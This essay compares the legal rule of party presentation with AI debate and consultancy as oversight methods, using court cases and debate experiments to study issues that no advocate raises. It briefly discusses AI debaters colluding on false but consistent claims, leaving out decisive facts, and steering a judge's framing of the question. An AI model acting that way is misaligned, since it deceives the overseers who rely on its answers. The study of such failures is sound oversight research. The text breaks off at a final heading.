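# Party presentation and the blind spots of AI debate and adversarial oversight

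## How courts and AI debates limit what a judge hears

Party presentation is the rule, in the United States and other common-law countries, that the parties to a case choose the issues and arguments and the court decides only those. AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Two systems argue against each other, and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. Under both procedures, the judge works from what the advocates choose to say. An unraised issue is a fact, argument or question that would matter to a correct decision but that no advocate raises. A procedure has a blind spot when it systematically leaves out some kind of issue.

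Suppose a homeowner refuses to pay a builder's last bill because the new roof leaks. The homeowner's lawyer blames careless work, the builder's lawyer blames a storm, and the judge finds that the work was careless. Nobody mentions that the manufacturer recalled that batch of tiles a year earlier because they crack in frost, however well a roofer lays them. The judge reasoned soundly from what the two sides offered but still blamed the wrong cause. Two AI debaters arguing the same question could also have left out the recall.

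### Party presentation in court

In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), the Supreme Court threw out a new trial that an appeals court had ordered on a ground the prisoner never argued. The Supreme Court said that the parties "frame the issues for decision" and the court acts as a neutral arbiter. The premise is that parties with competent lawyers "know what is best for them", in older wording that the law firm Duane Morris quotes. A judge who happened to read about the tile recall in a newspaper could not ordinarily base the judgment on it.

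A party can lose an argument by waiver, which means giving it up on purpose, or by forfeiture, which means failing to make it in time. A lawyer who never thought of an argument therefore forfeits it. The distinction matters in American criminal appeals, where a court cannot review a waived argument but may still review a forfeited one for "plain error", an obvious mistake that affects a party's substantial rights. *Party presentation* (Little, 2025), a column on the *Clark* decision, cites this power as evidence that the bar on unraised arguments is a presumption with many exceptions.

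A court acts *sua sponte*, or "of its own will" in the federal courts' glossary (reproduced by Public.Law), when it takes up a point neither side has made. How freely courts may do this is in dispute. The opinion in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), available on FindLaw, calls party presentation "supple, not ironclad". But in an opinion in its *Order List* (2026), the Supreme Court reversed an appeals court for raising a broader question than the parties had, and described party presentation as a feature that distinguishes adversarial from inquisitorial justice.

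In inquisitorial systems, used in France and Italy among other countries, the court itself investigates. A French investigating judge gathers evidence about an offence and decides whether to send the accused to trial, and trial judges can order further examination of evidence if they find the two sides' presentation inadequate. On points of law, many of these courts follow the maxim *iura novit curia*, "the court knows the law", and apply the relevant law even if neither party has cited it. But these systems generally forbid a civil court to award more than the claimant asked for, so the parties still set the scope of a lawsuit, as they do in common-law courts. In the roof case, an inquisitorial judge could have sent an expert to look at the tiles, but whether the recall came out would still have depended on someone thinking to ask about the tiles and not only the nails.

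### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for questions whose answers people cannot check directly. Two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to favour whichever debater "said the most useful true thing". The contest is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater's only goal is to win.

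In a worked example of AI debate, two debaters argue about where a traveller should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when a debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post introducing the idea to general readers, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

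This debate leaves out nearly everything else about the trip, including Bali's beaches and Alaska's summer temperatures, and it is meant to. Irving and colleagues reason that a single line of argument between strong opponents can stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments, because a debater with a better reply at any point would have used it. They support this with a mathematical result about idealised judges, but for human judges the method depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. On this reasoning, most omissions ought to be harmless. The worrying ones are those that would have changed the verdict, and a judge may not be able to identify them from the transcript alone.

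To measure what an opponent contributes, experimenters need a procedure without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert argues for one of two answers, assigned at random so that it is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions. The judge alone must draw out contrary evidence. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead let the AI system defend its own answer, because making a consultant argue for answers it would reject can make consultancy look artificially weak. Their form of debate adds a critic, an AI system that assesses the other's answer and points out any faults, but is free to agree.

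People can use the resulting verdicts to answer questions or to train models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person who questions a single model and then decides whether to accept its answer is already in something like a consultancy. Debate was originally meant for training. Models are rewarded for winning, which strengthens the behaviour that won, and the trained model can then answer questions without a debate. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggested that a second model, trained to predict human verdicts, could judge most of the training debates.

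An omission may do more damage in training than in a single decision. A judge who never hears of the recall makes one wrong decision about a roof, but a training process that repeatedly rewards answers with such omissions could produce a system that habitually leaves out product defects. In a related point, Elasky and colleagues distinguish rewarding a wrong answer, which teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, from rejecting a right one, which only withholds a reward.

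### Four reasons an issue goes unraised

The silence about the tiles could have any of four explanations, which call for different remedies.

**No advocate knows of it.** If neither lawyer has heard of the recall, more rounds of argument will not help, though more investigation might. An advocate can also have the decisive document and overlook what it implies. Michael and colleagues gave their human debaters the full text of the story under discussion, yet when judges reached the wrong verdict, the debater on the correct side had often failed to present important evidence from the text.

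**No advocate gains by raising the issue.** Suppose both sides know about the recall. The builder has put the same tiles on forty other roofs and fears a complaint about each. The homeowner plans to sell the house and does not want the defect on a public record. Each would rather risk losing the case than mention the recall. Having an opponent helps only when the silence suits just one side. In a consultancy, where one speaker addresses the judge, the silence need only suit that speaker.

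**It cannot be conveyed to the judge within the rules.** An advocate knows of the issue and wants to raise it, but has no permitted or practicable way to do so. *Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law* explains that American judges may exclude relevant evidence when the danger of prejudice, confusion or delay substantially outweighs its value, and that the privilege covering conversations between lawyer and client keeps evidence out for reasons unrelated to truth. In AI debate the obstacle is more likely to be length or difficulty. *The limits of AI safety via debate* gives the example of a debater making a claim about the video game Fortnite to a judge from 1800. The debater would first have to establish that electricity, computers and the internet exist. Irving and colleagues also worry about conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence together, since a debate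 follows one line of argument at a time. If the only sign of bad tiles were a slight excess of leaks across ten thousand roofs, a debater might struggle to convey that in a few short statements.

**The question put to the judge can exclude a possible answer.** A judge who must blame either careless work or a storm cannot blame defective tiles. Debate experiments often offer exactly two options. Michael and colleagues traced some of the wrong verdicts in their experiments to questions that assumed something false or had a plainly wrong official answer. They also warn that an AI debater might persuade a judge to frame the question in a way that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests.

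These explanations overlap. A point outside the question will seldom win anyone the case, so excluding it also removes the incentive to mention it. The distinction still matters because changing how advocates are rewarded will not bring out an issue that no available verdict can reflect, and someone has to rewrite the question to do that.

### Where the comparison between courts and debate breaks down

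It is much easier to explain why both sides would stay silent about an issue in court than in an AI debate. Litigants have reputations, other customers and future dealings to protect, and they can settle a case or agree not to contest a fact. The debaters Irving and colleagues describe are rewarded only for winning, so one of them has a reason to raise any issue that would move the judge towards either answer. This is why Irving and colleagues were wary of rewarding both debaters for seeming honest, since the two could then collude on false but consistent statements. But strict opposition is a design choice, and in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues the proposer and the critic can both win. Even strict opponents gain nothing from raising a point that discredits both their answers equally, unless the judge also rewards a debater for showing that the question cannot be settled, as Irving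 and colleagues recommend.

Lawyers owe duties of candour to the court. The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer to disclose binding legal authority that goes directly against the client if the other side has missed it, and American prosecutors must hand over evidence favourable to the accused. But a lawyer in a civil case generally need not volunteer damaging facts that nobody has asked about. AI debaters have whatever duties their designers give them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the debaters' instructions make winning the primary objective and forbid conceding the assigned statement. In the less combative 2018 proposal, debaters choose their own answers and the judge may punish misleading statements, but only those the opponent exposes, which is a weak safeguard when the opponent has not noticed anything wrong.

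Courts and debate judges also treat silence differently. When a court treats an argument as forfeited, it declines to consider it and draws no conclusion about its merit. In the original debate scheme, the judge is supposed to find a claim more credible if nobody refutes it. Michael and colleagues accept that real debaters may not be skilled enough to support this inference, and suggest as a fallback that judges decide only when one side has given positive proof. This fallback gives up part of the appeal of short debates.

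Courts aim for accuracy, but they also aim to respect the parties' freedom to run their own cases and to bring disputes to an end. *Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law* gives the example of limitation periods, which bar old claims for the sake of finality. A court that leaves an issue alone may therefore be working as intended, even when the result is factually wrong. Someone overseeing an AI system has reason to stop a debate at some point to limit its cost, but no comparable reason to respect a debater's choice of argument. So counts of unraised issues in court records overstate the failures that would concern such an overseer, at least where the parties knew what they were giving up.

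Finally, opposing lawyers often have very unequal skill and money, and Little regards that inequality as the trouble with an absolute rule of party presentation. Debate can avoid this. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes training a model to win debates against a copy of itself, and Irving and colleagues favour matched debaters because a much stronger one could tell lies the other could not refute. But two copies have learned from the same data and are likely to be ignorant of the same things, whereas lawyers from rival firms have separate chances of having heard about the tiles.

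## What the party presentation rule says and how it is defended

In four cases since 2008, the US Supreme Court has undone an appeals court's decision because the judges acted on a point without any party asking them to. Such opinions are good evidence of what judges with long experience of advocates think is worth protecting, and what they will give up to protect it, but only weak evidence on whether the rule makes verdicts more accurate, because courts very rarely decide the same case both with and without the unraised issue.

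### Four reversals

Michael Greenlaw belonged to a gang that sold crack cocaine in Minneapolis. A jury convicted him of seven drug and firearms offences, including two counts of carrying a gun during a drug crime. The second gun conviction carried a mandatory minimum of 25 years, but the trial judge imposed only 10, over the prosecution's objection. Greenlaw appealed, arguing that his total sentence of 442 months was too long. The government did not appeal. It mentioned the judge's mistake only to show that Greenlaw had no cause for complaint, and asked the appeals court to leave the sentence alone. The appeals court rejected all of Greenlaw's arguments and then, on its own initiative, ordered the missing 15 years added to his sentence, for a total of 622 months.

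The Supreme Court vacated that decision in *Greenlaw v. United States* (2008). Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion relied on the cross-appeal rule, under which an appeals court may not change a judgment to benefit a party that has not itself appealed. She treated the rule as an example of party presentation. She also noted that Congress had reserved the decision to pursue government appeals of sentences to a few senior Justice Department officials, and that judges who corrected sentences unasked would be making that decision for them. And a defendant who knew he risked another 15 years might have argued his appeal differently or tried to drop it.

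The prosecutors and judges knew about the sentencing error, which the majority called plain, but the rule kept the sentence in place. Ginsburg cites an 1865 case with a similar result, in which the winners of an award complained that it was too small. An earlier decision made clear that they had no right to any award, but they kept the money because their opponent had not appealed.

The government had at least mentioned the error in *Greenlaw*, but in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020) the appeals court raised a question of its own. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, an immigration consultant in California, charged clients $6,800 each to apply for a route to legal residence that she knew had closed to them. Prosecutors charged her under a law that makes it a crime to encourage or induce someone to stay in the country illegally. She argued that the law did not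 cover her conduct, that it was too vague, and that it violated her own rights to speak and to petition the government.

After hearing the appeal, the judges invited three organisations to file briefs as amici curiae ("friends of the court", outsiders to the case) and asked them, among other things, whether the law was overbroad. Under the overbreadth doctrine, a court can strike down a law that forbids a substantial amount of protected speech, even if the Constitution does not protect the conduct of the person challenging it. The judges gave the invited groups 20 minutes of oral argument and Sineneng-Smith's lawyer 10, and then held the law unconstitutional because it was overbroad, as the groups had argued.

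A unanimous Supreme Court vacated the decision as a "radical transformation" of the case, even though Sineneng-Smith's lawyer had by then adopted the overbreadth argument and the government had been able to answer it. When the appeals court reconsidered the appeal without the overbreadth question, it upheld her convictions. This is therefore one of the rare cases that judges have decided both with and without the added issue, and the issue changed the result.

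The overbreadth question soon returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen had sold more than 450 noncitizens a worthless route to citizenship through "adult adoption". After a jury convicted him under the same law, he saw that the appeals court had raised overbreadth in Sineneng-Smith's case, and he made the argument himself. The appeals court agreed with him. With the issue now properly before it, the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. It read "encourages or induces" in the narrow sense the words have in criminal law, covering only deliberate solicitation or assistance of specific unlawful acts. On that reading the law threatened little protected speech, and Hansen could not name one prosecution for such speech in 70 years.

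Both sides of the argument over party presentation can find some support in this sequel. The idea twice persuaded the appeals court but failed in the Supreme Court, which is a reason to be wary of points that judges raise themselves. But Hansen took the idea from the judges. If they had kept to Sineneng-Smith's own arguments, he might never have raised it, and the Supreme Court might not have settled what the law meant.

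The Supreme Court reversed again in *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025) because the appeals court had ordered a new trial based on a claim that the prisoner had never made and the state had never had a chance to answer. At Jeremiah Sweeney's murder trial in Maryland, a juror visited the scene of the shooting alone and told the other jurors about it. The two sides agreed to dismiss him and continue with eleven jurors, but nobody questioned the eleven about what they had heard. Sweeney was sentenced to life plus 30 years, as Little reports, and later challenged his imprisonment in federal court only on the ground that his lawyer should have asked for that questioning. The appeals court instead ruled that a "combination of extraordinary failures from juror to judge to attorney" had deprived him of his rights to confront witnesses and to have an impartial jury.

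The Supreme Court sent the case back for a decision on the claim Sweeney did make. That claim will be hard to win, because a federal court may grant it only if every fair-minded jurist would agree that every reasonable lawyer would have acted differently. The choice of argument, which the rule leaves to Sweeney and his lawyers, may therefore decide whether he gets a new trial.

Six months later, in *Margolin v. NAIJ* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the same appeals court again. An association of immigration judges was challenging a policy requiring the judges to get approval before giving speeches about their work. A federal statute sends most workplace complaints by government employees to an administrative board instead of the ordinary trial courts. The association accepted this and argued only that the statute didn't cover its own complaint. The appeals court held that the statute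 did cover it, but then asked whether the statute still kept *any* such complaints out of court, now that the President had removed several of the officials whose independence the scheme relied on. The court had not invited either side to address that question before it ordered fact-finding on how well the board was working.

No justice recorded a dissent from the reversal. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, wrote that the appeals court's theory was also wrong in law, because a change in political circumstances does not alter what a statute means.

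The points that the appeals courts added varied in merit. The one in *Greenlaw* was correct, but the one in *Sineneng-Smith* failed when Hansen argued it. Two justices rejected the one in *Margolin*, and the Court expressed no view on the one in *Clark*. These cases don't show how often such points succeed, because the justices choose which cases to hear and have less reason to step in when an appeals court's intervention is sound.

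### Exceptions and the reach of the rule

The *Sineneng-Smith* opinion calls the rule "supple, not ironclad" because courts may play a "modest initiating role" in some circumstances. Anderson (2022), in *The Principle of Party Presentation*, advises a judge who notices an issue the parties did not raise to first determine whether the law requires, forbids or merely permits raising it. The recognised exceptions fit fairly well into these three categories.

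Federal judges must check at every stage that they have subject-matter jurisdiction, the legal power to hear a given kind of case, even if no party raises the issue, because the parties cannot agree to give a court a power that Congress and the Constitution have withheld. Miller (2023), in *Judge Silberman, Party Presentation, and the Non-Court Court*, recalls that the late Laurence Silberman, an appeals judge who took party presentation very seriously, would buy lunch for any clerk who found a jurisdictional defect that the parties had missed. Dodson (2015), in *Party Subordinance in Federal Litigation*, observes that this exception to party presentation is so well entrenched that it seems to imply that the parties' choices limit what the court can decide on all other matters. Dodson disputes that implication, arguing that the law binds a court while the parties' agreements generally do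 not.

*Margolin* does not fit neatly with the exception for jurisdiction. Whether the association could sue in an ordinary trial court was a question of jurisdiction, and the Supreme Court did not explain why the exception failed to apply. The reason may be that courts have a duty to raise jurisdictional questions so that they do not exceed their power, and the appeals court's question could only have expanded that power.

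Appeals courts may correct plain error but don't have to, and they reserve the power for errors that seriously damage the fairness, integrity or public reputation of the proceedings. In *Greenlaw*, the Supreme Court refused to let an appeals court use plain error to make an appellant worse off, because the Supreme Court had only ever used it to help a defendant who had come to it for review. Courts are also more willing to step in for people who have no lawyer. Pohlman (2022), in *The Sineneng-Smith Doctrine*, notes that a few courts go further and will raise an issue to prevent a miscarriage of justice or to settle a question of great public concern.

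Judges may also read the law correctly when both sides have misread it. Minnesota's highest court did so in 1990, in a case about a partly invalid search warrant. Neither side had argued that some of the seized evidence might still be admissible, but the court applied the doctrine that allows this. It said that its responsibility to decide according to law should not be "diluted by counsel's oversights" (quoted in Robins Kaplan, 2016). The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *US National Bank of Oregon* (1993), where an appeals court had asked the parties whether the statute they were arguing about still existed.

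The line between correcting the parties' law and deciding a different case is hard to draw. Pohlman sets out four readings of the 2020 decision. The strictest would confine courts to the legal theories that the parties advance. A looser one would let a court apply a new theory to an issue already in the case, but not add a new issue. The third would bar courts only from adding constitutional questions, and the narrowest only from adding overbreadth. Pohlman expected courts to settle on one of the two narrower readings. The two reversals since then make this doubtful. Neither involved overbreadth, and the question added in *Margolin* was about what a statute required, although constitutional arguments over the President's power to remove officials lay behind it.

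The rule's legal source is as unclear as its reach. Before 2020, according to Pohlman, neither the Supreme Court nor any federal appeals court had vacated a decision for breaching party presentation as such (*Greenlaw* rested on the cross-appeal rule). No statute seems to give the Court power to enforce the principle, and the 2020 opinion cites none. Lower courts still cited the decision in 134 cases within a year. Little also finds *Clark* unclear, a four-page opinion that the justices issued without oral argument. Little agrees that the appeals court should have asked the state to respond before ordering a new trial, but objects that the opinion does not say whether courts may still correct a miscarriage of justice under the rule.

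### The Supreme Court's own practice

Critics add that the Supreme Court does not follow the rule it enforces, even in *Sineneng-Smith* itself. Miller points out that the government's brief mentioned the appeals court's departure from the normal course of litigation but did not offer it as a reason to reverse. The parties argued about free speech, and the Cato Institute, a think tank that had filed a brief against the law, noted that the Court's opinion discussed neither side's argument.

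The justices anticipated the charge. They attached to the opinion a list of cases from the previous five years in which they had called for extra briefs or appointed amici, and argued that none resembled what the appeals court had done. Miller, who supports the rule, finds the length of the list suspicious. *Greenlaw* could have gone on a similar list. By the time that case reached the Supreme Court, the government agreed with Greenlaw that the longer sentence could not stand, so the justices appointed a private lawyer to defend it. He proposed a reading of the sentencing statute that nobody had put forward before, which the majority called clever but rejected.

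Individual justices have also shifted. Justice Samuel Alito dissented in *Greenlaw* because he thought courts had made the cross-appeal rule and could make exceptions to it. *January's criminal law arguments*, a 2026 column by Little, contrasts this with Alito's dissent in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), where he accused the majority of departing from the "standard rule on party presentation".

Miller suggests a partial justification for the double standard. The Supreme Court hears few cases a year and uses them to clarify the law for everyone, which it could not easily do if it had to answer only the questions the litigants raised. Silberman criticized it as a "non-court court", more interested in issues than in cases. In a 2026 column, *Text, history, and party presentation*, Proctor notes more neutrally that the principle weakens as a case moves up through the courts and the decision gains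 force as precedent. If the justices' practice reflects what they have learned from experience, it indicates that they are least willing to let the parties' silence settle the law when the decision will affect the most people.

### What the defences protect

Only some of the reasons for party presentation are about reaching correct decisions. The others would hold even if the rule made courts less accurate, and they give little guidance to someone designing an AI debate.

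Notice serves both fairness and accuracy. It is unfair for someone to lose on an argument they had no chance to answer, and their answer might have shown that the argument was wrong. Suppose the judge in the dispute over the leaking roof remembers the tile recall from a newspaper and blames the manufacturer. With a day's warning, one of the lawyers might have shown that the recall covered tiles from a different factory. Losing without warning does not wrong an AI debater, but its reply could correct the judge in the same way.

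This is a reason to hear both sides before deciding a new point, not to leave the point alone. Miller accepts that extra briefing can relieve the unfairness, though the article *Supplementing Supplemental Briefing* questions whether it works as well as courts assume. In *Greenlaw*, Alito similarly wrote that earlier warning achieves little when an error is so plain that no reply could change the outcome, and that when a reply might help, the court can ask for one or decline to take up the point. The need for notice alone cannot explain *Sineneng-Smith*, because the government had an opportunity to respond in that case.

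Miller considers neutrality the more fundamental defence. A judge who develops arguments for the parties may do so more readily for the side they sympathise with, and readers of the opinion often cannot tell which arguments came from the judge. This is partly a concern about legitimacy, because people who lose in court need to be able to believe that the judge was impartial. It is also a concern about accuracy, because a judge who already leans towards one answer and looks for missing arguments is likely to find them on that side, and will then be assessing their own arguments. The same could happen to a human or AI judge in a debate. Miller raises the possibility as a question and does not measure how often it happens.

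The rule does not fully prevent favouritism, because judges also choose when to enforce it. Little suspects that Alito did not object to *Clark* because it went against a criminal defendant, whereas *Greenlaw* had favoured one. This is a guess about one justice's motives, but a flexible rule does leave room for such choices. Preventing them would require a rigid rule with no exceptions.

The idea that advocates know their cases best conflates two claims. One is that parties know what is good for them. The government could reasonably decide that 15 more years in prison for Greenlaw were not worth pursuing. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, saw little harm to justice in releasing him at about 62, after almost 37 years in prison, instead of at 77. But respecting a party's decision about its own interests doesn't make the resulting judgment correct.

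The other claim, which Ginsburg borrowed from an earlier appeals judge, is that lawyers "almost always know a great deal more about their cases than we do". This applies even more to the judge of an AI debate, and it is a good reason for judges to distrust their own hunches. But knowledgeable advocates can still leave out an important point. In *Greenlaw* the prosecutors knew exactly what was wrong with the sentence and decided to leave it. The judge Ginsburg quoted was also thinking chiefly of lawyers for the United States, which he called the richest and best represented litigant to appear before his court. The claim is much weaker for an overworked defence lawyer, or for a debater that has never come across the relevant fact.

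Some of the other reasons for the rule, like finality, do not carry over to AI debate. Deference to the Justice Department in *Greenlaw* respected how Congress had divided authority within the government. *The Claim of Issue Creation on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Epstein, Segal and Johnson, 1996) describes the norm against creating issues as one thing that keeps justices from behaving like legislators, who are free to set their own agenda. An AI company does not usurp anyone's authority when it lets its judge ask a question the debaters have not raised.

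### Frost's objection and the problem of precedent

The most direct challenge to the rule concerns accuracy. *The Limits of Advocacy* (Frost, 2009) argues that federal courts not only settle disputes but also announce law that binds people who had no part in the case. When the parties leave out a relevant argument, whether by mistake or on purpose, a court that considers only what they said may state the law wrongly or incompletely. Frost concludes that judges must then raise the argument themselves, so long as they let the parties debate it and do not become advocates. Some landmark decisions rest on grounds that no party had raised, including *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), which barred state prosecutors from using illegally seized evidence. Raising an issue can also be more cautious, because it may let a court rule more narrowly than either side proposed.

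Anderson, who defends the rule, thinks judges need more than a "better" theory of the case to depart from it. They should explain which interests of the judiciary outweigh the parties' control of their case. Frost and Anderson both accept that judges may sometimes raise new issues, but they disagree about how much justification this requires. Frost argues that the danger of misstating the law gives judges a duty to raise an issue the parties missed. Anderson presumes that judges should stay silent unless something about the case is exceptional.

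A different reply is that law made without the parties' help may be bad law. When the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, it criticized *Roe* partly because no party had raised the trimester framework that *Roe* used to decide when states could regulate abortion. Coale (2024) builds on this to suggest that party presentation can help later courts separate the binding part of an opinion (the holding) from incidental remarks (dicta). Courts could then give less weight to a statement that nobody argued for or against. This addresses Frost's concern about people outside the case by limiting the effect of untested statements on later cases. It helps less when a statement was argued but is wrong because both sides left something out.

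That problem has become pressing in gun litigation. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court told judges to measure gun laws against the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. Some doubted that judges could do the history. The Court replied in a footnote, citing *Sineneng-Smith*, that courts may decide a case "based on the historical record compiled by the parties". The government usually has to supply that record. Proctor asks what happens if it does so badly, or offers faulty evidence that its opponent fails to challenge.

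Proctor answers that the footnote permits judges to rely on the parties' record but does not forbid them to look beyond it. The history bears on what the Constitution means, and judges have a duty to get the law right. Proctor distinguishes changing the parties' question from looking for more information about it, and thinks that the latter is legitimate, though judges should do it cautiously. Proctor expects party presentation to do little harm in gun cases, where amici supply a great deal of historical research. To remedy the bad precedents it produces elsewhere, Proctor proposes that courts be more willing to revisit earlier decisions once it becomes clear that they were wrong.

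Proctor's distinction is useful for AI debate, where letting a judge look up a fact is a much smaller change than letting the judge rewrite the question. The remedy is harder to apply. Frost's concern does extend to debates used for training, whose verdicts shape later answers much as precedents govern later cases. But a court that doubts a precedent can reread the opinion, see which arguments the earlier judges considered, and overrule it. Tracing a trained model's habit back to the verdicts that produced it is much harder, and the debate transcripts would not show what the debaters left out.

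## Court records of issues that neither side raised

A court file, like a debate transcript, contains only what someone put into it, so an omission becomes apparent only if an outsider or a judge later raises the missing point. That happened in four well-known US Supreme Court cases, and the parties' silence had a different cause in each.

### Nobody in the case knew

In June 2008 the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Louisiana could not execute Patrick Kennedy for raping a child. The Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". The Court interprets that phrase by society's "evolving standards of decency", which it gauges partly by counting the jurisdictions that allow a punishment. Six states allowed execution for child rape and 44 did not. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion grouped the federal government with the 44, because Congress had extended the death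 penalty to several other crimes in 1994 but not to this one.

That was a mistake, because a 2006 act of Congress let military courts impose the death penalty for the rape of a child. The act would have helped Louisiana's case, but the state's lawyers did not cite it, no other brief mentioned it, and none of the justices noticed it. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the four justices who would have upheld the death sentence, accepted that Congress had passed no such law. He argued only that this meant little, since very few child-rape cases reach the federal courts.

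Colonel Dwight Sullivan, a military lawyer, spotted the error within three days. His post on a military-justice blog, CAAFlog's *The Supremes dis the military justice system* (2008), quoted the 2006 provision and corrected the number of jurisdictions from six to seven. The New York Times reported the story on 2 July. The same day, the Justice Department said it had mistakenly failed to brief the Court on the law, according to JURIST's *DOJ admits overlooking military law in Supreme Court child rape case*. President George W. Bush had signed an order putting the new military rules into effect the year before, so somebody in the executive branch knew about them, but nobody arguing or deciding the case did.

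Louisiana's *Petition for Rehearing* argued that the 2006 law cast doubt on the national consensus. The Justice Department agreed and argued for a strong presumption that a recent decision by Congress and the President reflects society's views. The justices asked for more briefs, which was unusual, but in October they voted seven to two against rehearing. In a footnote added to the opinion, they acknowledged the omission and said it did not affect their reasoning.

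Justice Kennedy gave the majority's reasons in a statement attached to the order in *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008). He wrote that military law had allowed the death penalty for rape since at least 1863, yet the Court had ignored this in 1977 when it barred execution for the rape of an adult woman. The military had also executed no one since 1961. He added that a punishment Congress authorizes for the military is not necessarily one the country accepts for civilians.

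*Is Military Law Relevant to the "Evolving Standards of Decency"* (Yung, 2008) had reached a similar conclusion while the petition was still pending. Yung reviewed the 27 Supreme Court opinions that had applied the "evolving standards" test and found none that counted the military code as evidence of a national consensus. Yung also noted that the 2006 law made no new conduct punishable by death, because the older military law already allowed execution for the rape of a child or an adult. A reader commenting under Sullivan's post had suggested checking the Court's earlier cases before blaming the justices.

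Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, also voted against rehearing, but he criticized the majority. He wrote that public opinion had been "irrelevant" to its decision and that it had in the end relied on its own judgment of what punishment was acceptable (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Supreme Court Modifies Kennedy v. Lousiana*). If he was right, no fact about federal law could have changed the result.

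The case is therefore strong evidence that many able lawyers can miss a statute that bears directly on their argument, but much weaker evidence that the miss led to a wrong decision. Still, the five justices who found the omission harmless were the same five who had made it, and they would have had to reopen a decided case if they had found that it mattered. The military law might have carried more weight if they had known about it before they voted.

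More rounds of argument between the same lawyers would probably not have helped, because Louisiana already had a motive to raise the point but needed someone who knew military law.

### One side knew and kept quiet

The parties in *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993) deliberately left an issue unraised. In 1986 a federal regulator allowed the bank to sell insurance to customers nationwide from its branch in Banks, Oregon, a town of 489 people. The regulator relied on a 1916 law that let national banks sell insurance in places with up to 5,000 inhabitants. Trade associations of insurance agents sued, arguing that the law covered only local customers.

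There was some doubt about whether the law still existed. The official code of federal statutes had left it out since 1952, with a note that Congress had repealed it in 1918. But Congress seemed to think otherwise, because it had amended the provision in 1982. The agents knew all this, and in their opening brief on appeal they mentioned the possible repeal and then observed that everyone concerned had assumed the law was valid.

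The appeals court told both sides to be ready to discuss the repeal. At the hearing, the agents' lawyer declined to argue that Congress had repealed the law. When the court ordered written briefs on the question, the agents urged it to decide but took no position. The court then held that Congress had repealed the law and ruled for the agents on that ground.

Miller suggests that the agents had tactical reasons for refusing. A ruling that the law no longer existed would be more likely to attract the Supreme Court's attention, and the agents probably thought their best chance was a narrower victory in the appeals court. This is an inference from their position, and their lawyers are not known to have said it. The U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument (1993) contains a simpler explanation. The government's lawyer recalled that the agents had seen no real question about the law's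 validity after regulators, banks and the insurance industry had relied on it for more than 70 years. The two explanations may both be true, since the agents would have had less reason to risk Supreme Court review for an argument they thought was weak.

The Supreme Court took the case and unanimously rejected the repeal argument. The quotation marks in the 1916 act, as printed, seemed to put the insurance provision inside an older banking statute, which Congress rewrote in 1918 without it. Justice David Souter concluded from the act's structure, title and subject matter that the quotation marks were in the wrong place. The provision belonged to the Federal Reserve Act, and the 1918 law had not changed that part of it.

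Souter nevertheless found nothing wrong with the appeals court's decision to raise the question. If litigants could bind a court by agreeing on what the law was, he wrote, they could obtain its opinion on "hypothetical Acts of Congress or dubious constitutional principles". But raising the question delayed the original dispute. Seven years after the regulator's decision, the appeals court had still not decided whether a bank in a small town could sell insurance to customers elsewhere, as the agents had asked it to do.

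### The government would not use its own statute

Charles Dickerson confessed to taking part in a series of armed bank robberies. The trial judge excluded the confession because Dickerson had not received the warnings about his rights to silence and a lawyer that police must give under *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966). In 1968 Congress had passed a law, section 3501, that required federal judges to admit any voluntary confession, even without those warnings. Federal prosecutors could have cited it, but the Justice Department had a policy of not doing so.

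In *United States v. Dickerson* (1999), the appeals court applied section 3501 anyway and ruled the confession admissible. The majority accused the Justice Department of "elevating politics over law" by forbidding the local prosecutors to invoke the statute, even though a jury might well acquit Dickerson without the confession. Judge Michael dissented, arguing that the court should not have considered an issue the department had chosen not to present (Cassell 1999).

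Raising section 3501 could have helped prosecutors win, but the department's interests went beyond one set of robberies. A brief on behalf of former attorney general Benjamin Civiletti, published by his law firm Venable (2000), described the department's silence as a "considered decision" that belonged to the executive branch. It also pointed to the value, for prosecutors, of being able to predict accurately whether a judge will admit a confession. Like the builder who has put the recalled tiles on forty other roofs, the department could accept losing a single case but had to live with the consequences of an argument in all the others. An AI debater that is rewarded separately for each debate has no such wider interest unless its training gives it one.

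When Dickerson appealed, the Supreme Court declined to consider whether the lower court should have raised section 3501. Miller reads this as tacit approval. No party would defend the statute, so the justices appointed the law professor Paul Cassell to do it. According to the Federalist Society's summary, they decided seven to two that Congress could not overrule *Miranda* by statute.

As a student, Miller published an argument that courts should consider section 3501 without waiting for the government to raise it, and the appeals court cited it. He now calls that argument "seriously mistaken". Yet the department's silence did harm even though the statute turned out to be invalid. For more than 30 years, an act of Congress on the admission of confessions went largely unused, and the Supreme Court did not rule on whether it was valid.

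### Both sides accepted the same reading

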